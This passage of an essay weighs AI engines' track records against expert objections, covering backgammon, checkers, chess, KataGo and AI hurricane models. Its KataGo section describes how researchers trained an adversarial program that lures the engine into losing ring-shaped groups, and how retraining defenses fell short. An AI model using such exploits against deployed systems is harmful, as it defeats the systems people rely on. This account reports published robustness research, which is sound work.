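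TD-Gammon performed both of these rollouts itself, so they are partly circular. The rules determine the score of each finished game, and the dice lead both sides into a wide range of positions, but TD-Gammon chose all the moves. If it was bad at exploiting an exposed piece, for example, its rollouts would make slotting look safer than it is. Tesauro acknowledges the concern but thinks it matters little in practice. Players had already found that a program of only intermediate strength gave reliable rollouts of most ordinary positions, although it was less reliable on whether to double the stakes.

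He also explains how a program with inaccurate evaluations can choose well between plays. TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is as large as its whole advantage in the Sylvester case. But two candidate plays lead to very similar positions, and the network tends to misjudge both by about the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel when the program compares them. This should help in rollouts too. The errors are less likely to cancel if the experts' play leads to a kind of position that the program handles especially badly.

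The most persuasive check came from Kit Woolsey, a leading backgammon analyst, who went through dozens of TD-Gammon's games and used rollouts on all the difficult decisions. Because he didn't choose only striking examples, selection bias is a much smaller problem. He concluded that the program judged complex positions far better than he did, but that he was still better in some technical areas where a person can calculate the right play.

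TD-Gammon lost to people overall in each of its three sets of test games, by 13 points over 51 games with version 1.0, 7 points over 38 games with version 2.0 and 1 point over 40 games with version 2.1. Someone who judged its disputed plays by these results would have sided with the humans, and the rollouts suggest they would often have been wrong. According to Robertie, the program's remaining faults were small errors in the endgame and in doubling, which have little to do with how to play an opening 2-1.

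### Looking sixty moves ahead

A lost game is better evidence about a particular move when losses are rare. In 1990 the checkers program Chinook played fourteen games against Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life. Thirteen were draws, and Tinsley won the other. Schaeffer (1996), one of Chinook's developers, was moving its pieces in that game. He recalls in *Marion Tinsley* that as soon as he let go of the piece on Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and evaluated its own position as better.

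After several more moves, Chinook's evaluation fell to even. A few moves later it favored Tinsley, and Schaeffer's team eventually resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen through to the end of the game by move 11. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have had to look sixty moves ahead to discover that its tenth move was a losing one.

Here Tinsley objected before the result, named the exact move, and turned out to be right. The loss is also much stronger evidence than AlphaGo's win was. Suppose Chinook had a 10% chance of losing to Tinsley after a sound tenth move and was nearly certain to lose if the move was the mistake he said it was. Its loss would then favor his judgment by almost 10 to 1. The sixty-move analysis strengthens the case further, because it concerns the move itself and doesn't depend on what the players did later.

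The story comes from a tribute that Schaeffer published after Tinsley's death, and nobody would have had much reason to retell Tinsley's remark if the game had ended in a draw. Tinsley was also fallible. Chinook beat him twice in their 1992 match, although he won four games and the match.

Looking further ahead has a natural end point in games where a computer can cover every position. In chess, the result is an *endgame tablebase*, a table with the exact outcome of every position that has only a few pieces on the board. Programmers build one backward:

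1. The program lists every possible position with those pieces and marks the ones in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

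Apart from a programming error, a tablebase's answer is a proof under the rules used to build it, not a judgment about what a good position looks like, so it can overrule both grandmasters and engines. Tesauro notes that some simplified backgammon endings can also be played perfectly from a table. But the method works only if the computer can list all the positions, and Go has more board configurations than there are atoms in the universe.

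Even a complete table for Go might not have helped Lee choose move 78. If it had marked all his options as lost, it would have given him no reason to prefer one over another.

### Deep Blue and a resignation too soon

People can also make the opposite mistake and see brilliance in a machine's errors. In May 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's computer Deep Blue, by 3½ points to 2½. He won the first game, but Deep Blue's 44th move, an odd rook move, puzzled him. The move reportedly resulted from a bug in which the program failed to select a good move and fell back on a fail-safe. The statistician Nate Silver has suggested that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence, and that this contributed to his defeat in game 2.

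Kasparov's own account gives that theory little support. Leto's chess forum post *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)* quotes passages from *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov's book looking back on the match twenty years later. He remembers the machine from game 1 as a time-waster. Its 37th move in game 2 shook him instead. He expected Deep Blue to go after his pawns with its queen, but it made a quiet bishop move that he thought no computer would play.

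Eight moves later, Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned. He had noticed that he could move his queen toward the white king and start giving check. But he was exhausted, and he reasoned that a computer is good at calculating long series of checks and would never have allowed one that saved him. He deferred to a judgment that he only assumed the machine had made.

The next day his team told him that the final position was a draw. According to The Independent's notes on the game, he could have moved his queen to e3 and let White take a bishop. He would then have either won a bishop back or drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. The draw was hard to see. One participant in a forum discussion titled *Deep Blue* recalled that several people had spent all night with every computer they had before they could convince everyone.

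Deep Blue's programmers also tried the queen move on the computer. The Independent reported that C.J. Tan of the Deep Blue team came on stage during game 3 to announce that the computer had found a draw after several minutes. Kasparov had resigned partly because he trusted the machine's calculation, but when the team ran the move, the machine calculated that he could have drawn.

The verdict of a draw has since been challenged. By 2007 the engine Rybka had found a way for White to give back the bishop in return for a strong attack, apparently without allowing perpetual check. In the thread where Leto posted the passages, MikeGL tested this line in 2017 with a later engine, Stockfish 8, which found a different check for Black on move 49 and then evaluated the position as equal (0.00). Another forum member followed the line further and found no clear win, because White's king stayed too exposed.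 A third reported that the lines all led to drawn seven-piece endings, which tablebases cover.

One regular on the forum kept insisting that White wins, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says only "possibly drawn". Nobody in these discussions proved the result from the final position, because tablebases cover only the ends of the lines people chose to examine. But attempts to find a win kept failing as engines improved, so a draw is very likely. Stockfish 8 is now old, and anyone could repeat the test with a newer version in an afternoon.

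The bishop move that impressed Kasparov has fared much like AlphaGo's move 37. Within ten seconds, the engine on his laptop rated it only slightly better than the queen move he had expected. He now thinks people overrated it at the time. Deep Blue played a good move, followed it with several that Kasparov calls blunders, and won a game he could have drawn.

Kasparov had no record of Deep Blue's play, because IBM had shown him none of its games before the match. He believes he would have reacted quite differently if he had seen it make such a move before. This supports the record view, since he was inferring what the machine could do from a few moves that surprised him.

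### What would decide a dispute about one move

A win is better evidence about the player than about any one of its moves, though luck can still decide a short match. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of their five games. A later version then won 60 games out of 60 against professionals, which luck can't explain. That record gave people a good reason to bet on AlphaGo over a professional in a new dispute about a Go move, even though no one had checked the 60 games move by move.

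A win vindicates a disputed move only if the win would have been unlikely had the critics been right. That is rarely true early in a long game, when a player has plenty of time to recover from a small mistake. It is more often true near the end, or in a game like championship checkers, where a strong player seldom loses without making a serious error. The opponent must also have answered the move well. AlphaGo replied badly to Lee's move 78, and Kasparov resigned instead of replying to Deep Blue's last move, so neither win shows that the move was right.

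Because the rules of these games are complete, people can usually test a disputed move instead of arguing from the result. They can adapt the backgammon method by having a strong engine play many games from the position before the move, some with that move and some with the experts' alternative. Chess and Go have no dice, so the engine has to vary its choices a little to avoid repeating the same game. Distinguishing a 52% chance of winning from a 50% chance takes about 5,000 games with each move, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. The test should use engines that learned in different ways, in case one of them has a blind spot. The experts should also be able to suggest continuations, because their objection may depend on a reply that the engines overlook, as Leela Zero overlooked move 78.

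Such a test would show which move gives the engines better results. People who disagree about whether a move was brave, or whether it unsettled Lee, would need other evidence.

It would also be better to test every disputed move in a match, not just the famous ones. In game 5 against Lee, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like an error and compared it to AlphaGo's error in game 4, while Google wrote in its match diary that the move might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won the game. Judged by results alone, move 48 could be called a stroke of genius as fairly as move 37, but hardly anyone has called it one.

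## Can a program stronger than any expert be wrong where people are right?

KataGo, whose analysis later supported AlphaGo's move 37, plays far better Go than any human, but it badly misjudges some positions that a beginner would get right. This happens even though KataGo's long record should justify following it over people's objections, if any program's record can. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found these positions by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players, although it otherwise plays so badly that novices beat it.

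### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program learned only from its own side's moves, so it didn't need to become good at Go in general. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

An earlier version of the attack exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the strict rules of computer Go. In each of 250 games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won three of those games. Go players could reasonably call this a quirk of the rules. The researchers then blocked the trick and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness in how KataGo judges which stones are safe.

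A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, with KataGo playing black:

1. The attacker opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chances above 90%, and a strong human would also prefer its position.
2. On move 20 the attacker begins a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the square is dead, meaning that its owner cannot save it.
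3. From move 74 the attacker builds outward from these stones. KataGo's stones around them gradually form a ring, a group that loops around and joins up with itself.
4. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo could save it with a simple move and would then win by a huge margin.
5. KataGo plays elsewhere. Move 189 closes the trap, and nothing can save the ring or the game.

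For most of a typical game of this kind, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
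| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions in which it had thrown away a win, and it still chose a losing move every time.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, then studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a Go server, a version of KataGo set up by other people. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several other top engines.

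Pelrine's games settle the dispute much better than AlphaGo's win settled the argument about move 37. His plan made sense only if KataGo's evaluation was wrong, so he had committed to that view before the result. The capture followed directly from the disputed evaluation, and an expert could check that no defense remained.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a method that works locally but fails on large rings. From December 2022, he had KataGo start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against an updated network that searched only 32 visits per move.

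Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly compares neighboring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each defense they trained a new attacker:

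| Defense | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were still rings, but of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. People barely notice these differences, and someone who understands one ring can defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings but not the general idea. The transformer's failure also makes Wu's explanation less likely, at least as an account of one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

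One attack used no ring and instead led KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions stopped it from capturing one back. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defenses did make attacks require more resources, and the attackers' win rates are lower than the original 97%. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both designs. This network was also more robust, but Tseng and colleagues report that it remained vulnerable.

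In August 2026 the Go teacher Nate Morse told the blogger Frank Lantz that the most obvious attacks no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge. This was his impression, and he didn't describe a test. KataGo had already trained on rings when Tseng and colleagues beat it in 2024, so only a newly trained attacker could show whether the problem is gone. Morse expects that KataGo misjudges many other patterns, most of them harder for people to understand.

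### Mistakes that need no attacker

Engines also make mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. In a Go *ladder*, which teachers show to beginners, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture them on every move. The outcome usually depends on whether another stone lies in the path. The engine ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Yet it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

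The chess equivalent is a *fortress*, a position in which one side has far more pieces but no way to break through. In a composition by William Rudolph, White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop. White can give up both bishops to lock all sixteen pawns in place. Black's rooks then can't get past the pawns, and the game is a draw. A person can see this from the shape of the position. An engine may still rate Black's position highly because every line it searches ends with Black far ahead in material. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes Rudolph's position and other fortresses in a set of puzzles that are difficult for engines.

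Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which the engine Lc0 had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. A Stockfish score of +3 normally means a chance of winning above 99%, so an engine that scores a fortress that high is about as wrong as KataGo was about its ring. The game shows that an engine with a different design can find an error that a very strong one misses, but not how often Stockfish makes this mistake, because the people who trained the network Lc0 was using also wrote the paper and chose the example.

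Chess players now seldom dispute an engine's evaluation. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that they still sometimes doubted engines in closed or strategic positions until neural networks "almost entirely removed that doubt". Much of this new trust was reasonable because engines had improved greatly. But if people stop objecting, they will record fewer of the engines' remaining mistakes.

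#### The 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. It involves huge exchanges of territory, races between large groups with no room for error, and early choices that matter 100 moves later. Human analysts had found many of its key moves over years of study, but standard engines missed most of them.

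KataGo's developers write on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, that they addressed this by training KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors. They started about 70% of its practice games from the problem or variations of it, and gave it no information about which moves people thought were best. KataGo found one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days of training.

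The best human line had Black winning by three points, but KataGo then proposed new moves with which White seemed to win by one or two. Early human analysis supported these moves but didn't prove them, and KataGo still made large errors in some variations. Within a week, the program had gone from missing what people had found to possibly correcting them. Its earlier failures on the problem would have been a poor reason to reject the new moves.

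#### A comparison with perfect play

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that can solve certain Go endings exactly. In these endings, most of the board is already secure, and the remaining fights don't affect one another. The solver analyzes each fight separately and combines the results, so its answers are proven correct, like those of a chess tablebase.

With a strong network and 100 visits per move, KataGo chose a correct move in 74% of 22 difficult textbook problems and in 98% of 126 positions that arose when the solver played out simpler problems. In full games against the solver from those positions, with 500 visits per move, it kept its win 90.8% of the time.

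More search sometimes made KataGo worse. In one problem, it found a winning move after a moderate search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another, it estimated every move's chance of winning at below 40%, although one move wins by force. It eventually spent nearly all its search on a losing move. Husna and Müller cite similar behavior in chess, where Leela Chess Zero's network sometimes suggested the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

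The results show how far KataGo is from perfect play in these endings. But the researchers didn't give the puzzles to human players, so an expert who disagreed with KataGo might have been wrong too.

### Gradual trade-offs and exact sequences

Many of these mistakes fit the KataGo developer's view that engines judge gradual trade-offs far better than people and are weakest in sharp fights. He says it is unheard of for a person to beat a top engine by collecting small advantages over a whole game. In a sharp position, a single stone can decide whether twenty others survive, so two positions that look almost the same can have opposite results. Engines are still better than people on average in sharp positions.

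Sharpness explains ladders, the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem and endings decided by half a point. It explains rings and fortresses less well, since people can recognize those without much calculation. The Jane Street post lists blind spots for unusual shapes as a separate weakness, which seems to describe the ring problem better. Wu has said that such groups are normally very rare, so few would have appeared in KataGo's practice games.

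An analyst can use the explanation to sort objections. If a professional says that a stone looks badly placed, the engine is probably right, but she may well have found a mistake if she lists twelve moves that kill a group, which anyone can check by playing them out.

### What Shin Jinseo's two stones showed

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two black stones before KataGo's first move. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), this lead was worth about 18.5 points, and Shin won the series two games to one. Morse told Lantz that the ring attack played no part in his win.

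A handicap result measures how large a lead a player needs. It doesn't show that he plays as well as the engine, because he can lose ground all game and still win. KataGo gained on Shin in every game. In the first, he lost about 47 points and resigned when he was 28.8 behind. He lost about 14 points of his lead in the second and won by 4.5, and he lost about 7 in the third and won by 11.5. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those 7 points on purpose to keep the position simple.

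Shin started the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, so his victory didn't contradict the engine's evaluation. But 99% wasn't a good estimate of a person's chances. KataGo learns to predict results from games against itself, so its figures estimate each side's chances if both played like KataGo. Another engine, FineArt, gives professionals the same handicap in casual online games and, according to Morse, wins about 90% of them.

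Shin did better than that, but three games is a small sample. If he had a 10% chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two would have been under 3%. At 30% per game, it would have been 22%, so KataGo could still be the clear favorite in a rematch. Shin told reporters he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

The result also depends on the settings. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin had five hours for the game. Morse suspects that the organizers turned down features that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a handicap.

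Individual moves in the match raise the same difficulty as AlphaGo's. In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it ruined Shin's preparation. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports Shin's guess that the move lost KataGo about a point. It still helped KataGo win. In the second game, Shin could connect his stones safely or cut KataGo's central group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo calculated a lower chance of winning for Shin if he cut. He cut anyway and won. Since he started with a large lead, the win is weak evidence that the cut was the best move.

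Morse's comments on the match support the developer's explanation. He thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but couldn't reliably judge which of two lines was better when both left Shin ahead by seven to nine points. KataGo judges such positions far more accurately. This is one teacher's opinion, but it contradicts the common assumption that computers win by calculating.

### When rarity is a good answer

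Supporters of the record view can accept all these mistakes and still recommend following the engine. Rings, fortresses and composed problems rarely occur in ordinary play. Someone who always took KataGo's advice would lose a few games to its blind spots but still win far more games than someone who relied on human judgment.

For a student reviewing her own games, this is a good answer. Her positions come from ordinary play, nobody is steering them toward the program's blind spots, and a bad recommendation can lose her one game at most. She also has no better adviser unless she can recognize the exceptions.

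An engine's overall strength is a weaker reason to trust it once an expert has objected, because the objection may show that the position is one of the rare ones the engine misjudges. Suppose the engine misjudges one position in 10,000 and experts object every time. If they also wrongly object to one in 100 of the positions it judges correctly, a million positions produce 100 correct objections and about 10,000 wrong ones. The engine is right in 99% of the disputes, so a student should keep following it.

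Now suppose the experts object only when they can name a sequence that captures a group, and that they object wrongly in one ordinary position in 100,000. They still make 100 correct objections but only about 10 wrong ones, so the share of disagreements in which the engine is right falls to 9%, even though its mistakes are as rare as before. How much that rarity matters depends on how often experts wrongly raise the same kind of objection.

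The rarity of a program's mistakes offers no protection when someone else can choose the position. KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it for years. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. A count of ordinary games from those years would have given almost no warning, yet their attacker could then produce a ring in game after game. Morse finds such attacks boring because people can retrain KataGo on whatever it gets wrong, and that is a reasonable view of a program used as a study partner. But if a program screens insurance claims, a fraudster who discovers an unusual kind of claim that it wrongly approves will send more of them, and its accuracy on last year's claims won't protect the insurer.

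## How often do AI weather models beat the forecasters they contradict?

A weather model's record should be a better guide to the next storm than KataGo's was to games against the program that attacked it. That program steered KataGo into rings, but nobody can steer a hurricane toward a weather model's weaknesses. The forecasting record is also unusually complete. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, keeps them all, and can compare each with the real storm within days. Because the record includes the misses, selection bias matters much less here than with famous Go moves.

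In 2025, National Hurricane Center forecasters used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. The best model, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext, predicted storm tracks more accurately on average than the forecasters did. The forecasters, who could consult WeatherNext, were slightly better overall at predicting storm strength. But these are averages over all forecasts, and nobody appears to have published how often WeatherNext was right when it and the forecasters disagreed.

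### How the models work and how the NHC scores them

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how it changes, which takes a supercomputer hours. A learned model starts from a similar estimate but predicts the changes from patterns in decades of past weather, which takes minutes. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett explains that the two kinds make different errors, so forecasters learn more from having both.

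AI and physics-based weather models aren't fully independent, though. In *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Michael Lowry, the hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, says WeatherNext was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 and an archive of past storms. As far as he knows, its only information about today's atmosphere is a snapshot from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An error in that snapshot could make both models' forecasts wrong.

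An *ensemble* is a set of differing forecasts that one model makes for the same storm to show the range of possible outcomes. WeatherNext made 50 at a time in 2025. If the storm reaches a certain strength in 40 of the 50, a forecaster can read that as an 80% chance, provided the ensemble is well calibrated. But the forecasts are not independent, because they all come from one model and can share its biases.

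*Track error* is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, which the NHC measures in nautical miles (about 1.15 ordinary miles each). *Intensity error* is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum sustained wind, in knots (nautical miles per hour). The actual values come from the "best track", a smoothed history of the storm that NHC staff reconstruct afterward, so the forecasters' own organization produces the record used to judge the forecasts. This probably doesn't distort the longer-range scores much, because the smoothing typically shifts a position by only 5 to 10 miles, while three-day forecasts miss by an average of more than 60.

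Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the NHC also calculates *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behavior of past storms. In 2025, its three-day Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 294 nautical miles, while the official forecasts missed by 85, giving them a skill of 71%.

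### Hurricane Melissa

At 11 a.m. on Saturday, October 25, 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm southeast of Jamaica with winds of 70 mph. It became a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, with winds of at least 157 mph, in roughly 40 of WeatherNext's 50 forecasts. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". He predicted a peak of 155 mph within 48 hours, one step below Category 5 on the center's wind speed scale.

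Papin partly deferred to the model. He expected Melissa's winds to more than double in two days, and his forecast was at the high end of the models' range and closest to WeatherNext's average. He noted that WeatherNext had been one of the season's best intensity models. Others could check his reason for stopping one step short. He explained in his next discussion that little would hold Melissa back if it stayed far enough south of Jamaica.

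Six hours later, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), Papin raised the forecast peak to 160 mph. The share of WeatherNext's members reaching Category 5 was still about four fifths, but the models' track forecasts were now closer together, an eye was forming on satellite images, and a physics-based hurricane model called HAFS-A also reached Category 5. Papin moved closer to WeatherNext's forecast once independent evidence supported it, which is roughly in line with the conditional view. That night another forecaster kept the 160 mph peak in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), citing the physics-based hurricane models without mentioning WeatherNext.

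Early on Monday an aircraft crew measured winds that made Melissa a Category 5 hurricane, according to *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025). This was 42 hours after Papin had declined to forecast a Category 5. On Tuesday the storm struck Jamaica with winds of 185 mph, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

The result only weakly favors WeatherNext's 80% chance of Category 5. Papin gave no probability, but if he had put the chance at 50%, the outcome would favor WeatherNext's figure by 1.6 to 1. His forecast peak of 155 mph for Monday morning was also close to the 160 mph that the aircraft data indicated. He was much further off about Tuesday morning, when he expected Melissa to be inland with winds of 130 mph but it was still offshore and stronger than it had ever been.

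WeatherNext and ECMWF's AI model were also right on a smaller point that Saturday. They predicted that Melissa would move west or even west-southwest at first, while the leading physics-based models predicted a west-northwest drift toward Jamaica. Papin gave weight to the AI tracks because they had been the most accurate of the season. By 11 p.m., Melissa was moving slightly south of due west.

Later accounts make both sides' forecasts look better than they were. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that WeatherNext predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. But three days before landfall, Papin counted only about 40 of 50 ensemble members that reached Category 5 at any point, whether or not they were still that strong at landfall. The count reached 48 of 50 in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025),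 less than two days before landfall. The company may have used a different count or a different version of the model.

Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) claim in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The timing matches Discussion 18, but that discussion forecast that Melissa would peak at sea and weaken to 150 mph (Category 4) before it reached Jamaica. The next morning, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025), a third forecaster still expected a Category 4 landfall. The original forecasts are public and dated, so anyone can check these claims.

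This storm is the best-known example of an AI model outdoing hurricane forecasters, but over the whole storm, the NHC's intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model's at nearly every range, according to the same preview. In its slides, NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, rates WeatherNext's track forecasts as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

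One storm can't show whether the forecasters or the models are usually right. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared the official forecasts with the models over the season, using the same forecast times for each. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. WeatherNext's figures are for the average of its ensemble. HCCA is a *consensus aid*, which combines several models and corrects for their past biases.

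| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: WeatherNext | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: WeatherNext | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
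| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe WeatherNext as slightly better than the official forecast at the shorter ranges in the Atlantic. They were comparing skill, which at three days was 77% for WeatherNext and 72% for the official forecast. The difference looks larger when measured by error, since WeatherNext's errors were 15% to 18% smaller between one and three days ahead. At five days the official forecast's error was 5 miles smaller than WeatherNext's, and HCCA, a consensus aid, had a smaller error than both. The five-day comparison includes only 59 forecasts made six hours apart, or about fifteen days' worth, so the order could easily change in another season. Two other consensus aids, TVCA and FSSE, had larger errors than WeatherNext at every range in the Atlantic.

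James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, published preliminary figures in October 2025 that looked better for WeatherNext than the final ones. Lowry reported in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) that WeatherNext had beaten the official track forecasts and was the top model for both track and intensity. Most of the difference between the preliminary and final figures disappears if the two ocean basins are combined, as Franklin's charts seem to do. When the final errors are weighted by the number of forecasts in each basin, WeatherNext's track errors are smaller than the official ones at every range. They average 57 miles against 68 at three days, and 134 against 143 at five days, where the whole advantage comes from the eastern Pacific.

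The intensity errors, in knots, look different:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: WeatherNext | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: WeatherNext | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
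| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

Lowry later wrote that WeatherNext had beaten the official intensity forecast across most periods. In the final Atlantic figures, it was more accurate at three of the eight lead times the NHC scores (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied at a fourth. In the eastern Pacific, it was less accurate at all eight. With the basins combined, the official forecast had the smaller error at every lead time, though by only about a tenth of a knot or less at 36 and 48 hours. Franklin's ranking of WeatherNext against other individual models is better supported, since WeatherNext was the most accurate of them through four days in the combined figures.

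Like Melton's college counselors, the forecasters could see a mechanical prediction and depart from it. Their track errors would have been smaller on average if they had copied WeatherNext. Their own judgment and the other models seem to have helped them with intensity. One likely reason is that forecasters can read wind measurements from aircraft inside the storm, which a global snapshot may not represent well. In the Atlantic, their percentage advantage on intensity was largest for 12-hour forecasts, when fresh measurements should help most.

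The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because WeatherNext wasn't yet available. Hogsett still advises people to rely on the official forecast, which he describes as more skillful than any individual model. The official forecast outperformed the older models over 2023–25, but not WeatherNext's track forecasts in 2025.

WeatherNext's lead in track forecasting has grown in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Lowry reports Franklin's figures through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. WeatherNext had smaller track errors than any other public model and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both. These figures are preliminary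 and the season isn't over, but a second season of leading on track and not on intensity makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

### What the AI models got wrong

An AI model that predicts a storm's track well may still be unreliable on its intensity. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model had a smaller average track error across the two basins than the official forecast. But its intensity forecasts had essentially no skill, meaning that a baseline that ignores the current state of the atmosphere would have done about as well. Someone who trusted those intensity forecasts because the model's tracks were excellent would have prepared for a much weaker storm than the one that came.

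Lowry blames much of this on the training data, which are too coarse to capture a hurricane's small, violent core. Training to reduce average error on such data produces forecasts in which hurricanes weaken too quickly. WeatherNext's developers got around this by adding the recorded winds of past hurricanes to the training data. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity in 2025, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

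In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for its AI model that cut the intensity error on the storms of 2025 to about a third. ECMWF already knew how the model had failed on those storms, so a new season will be a harder test. The correction doesn't yet apply to the AI ensembles, which professional forecasters use more than the single forecast.

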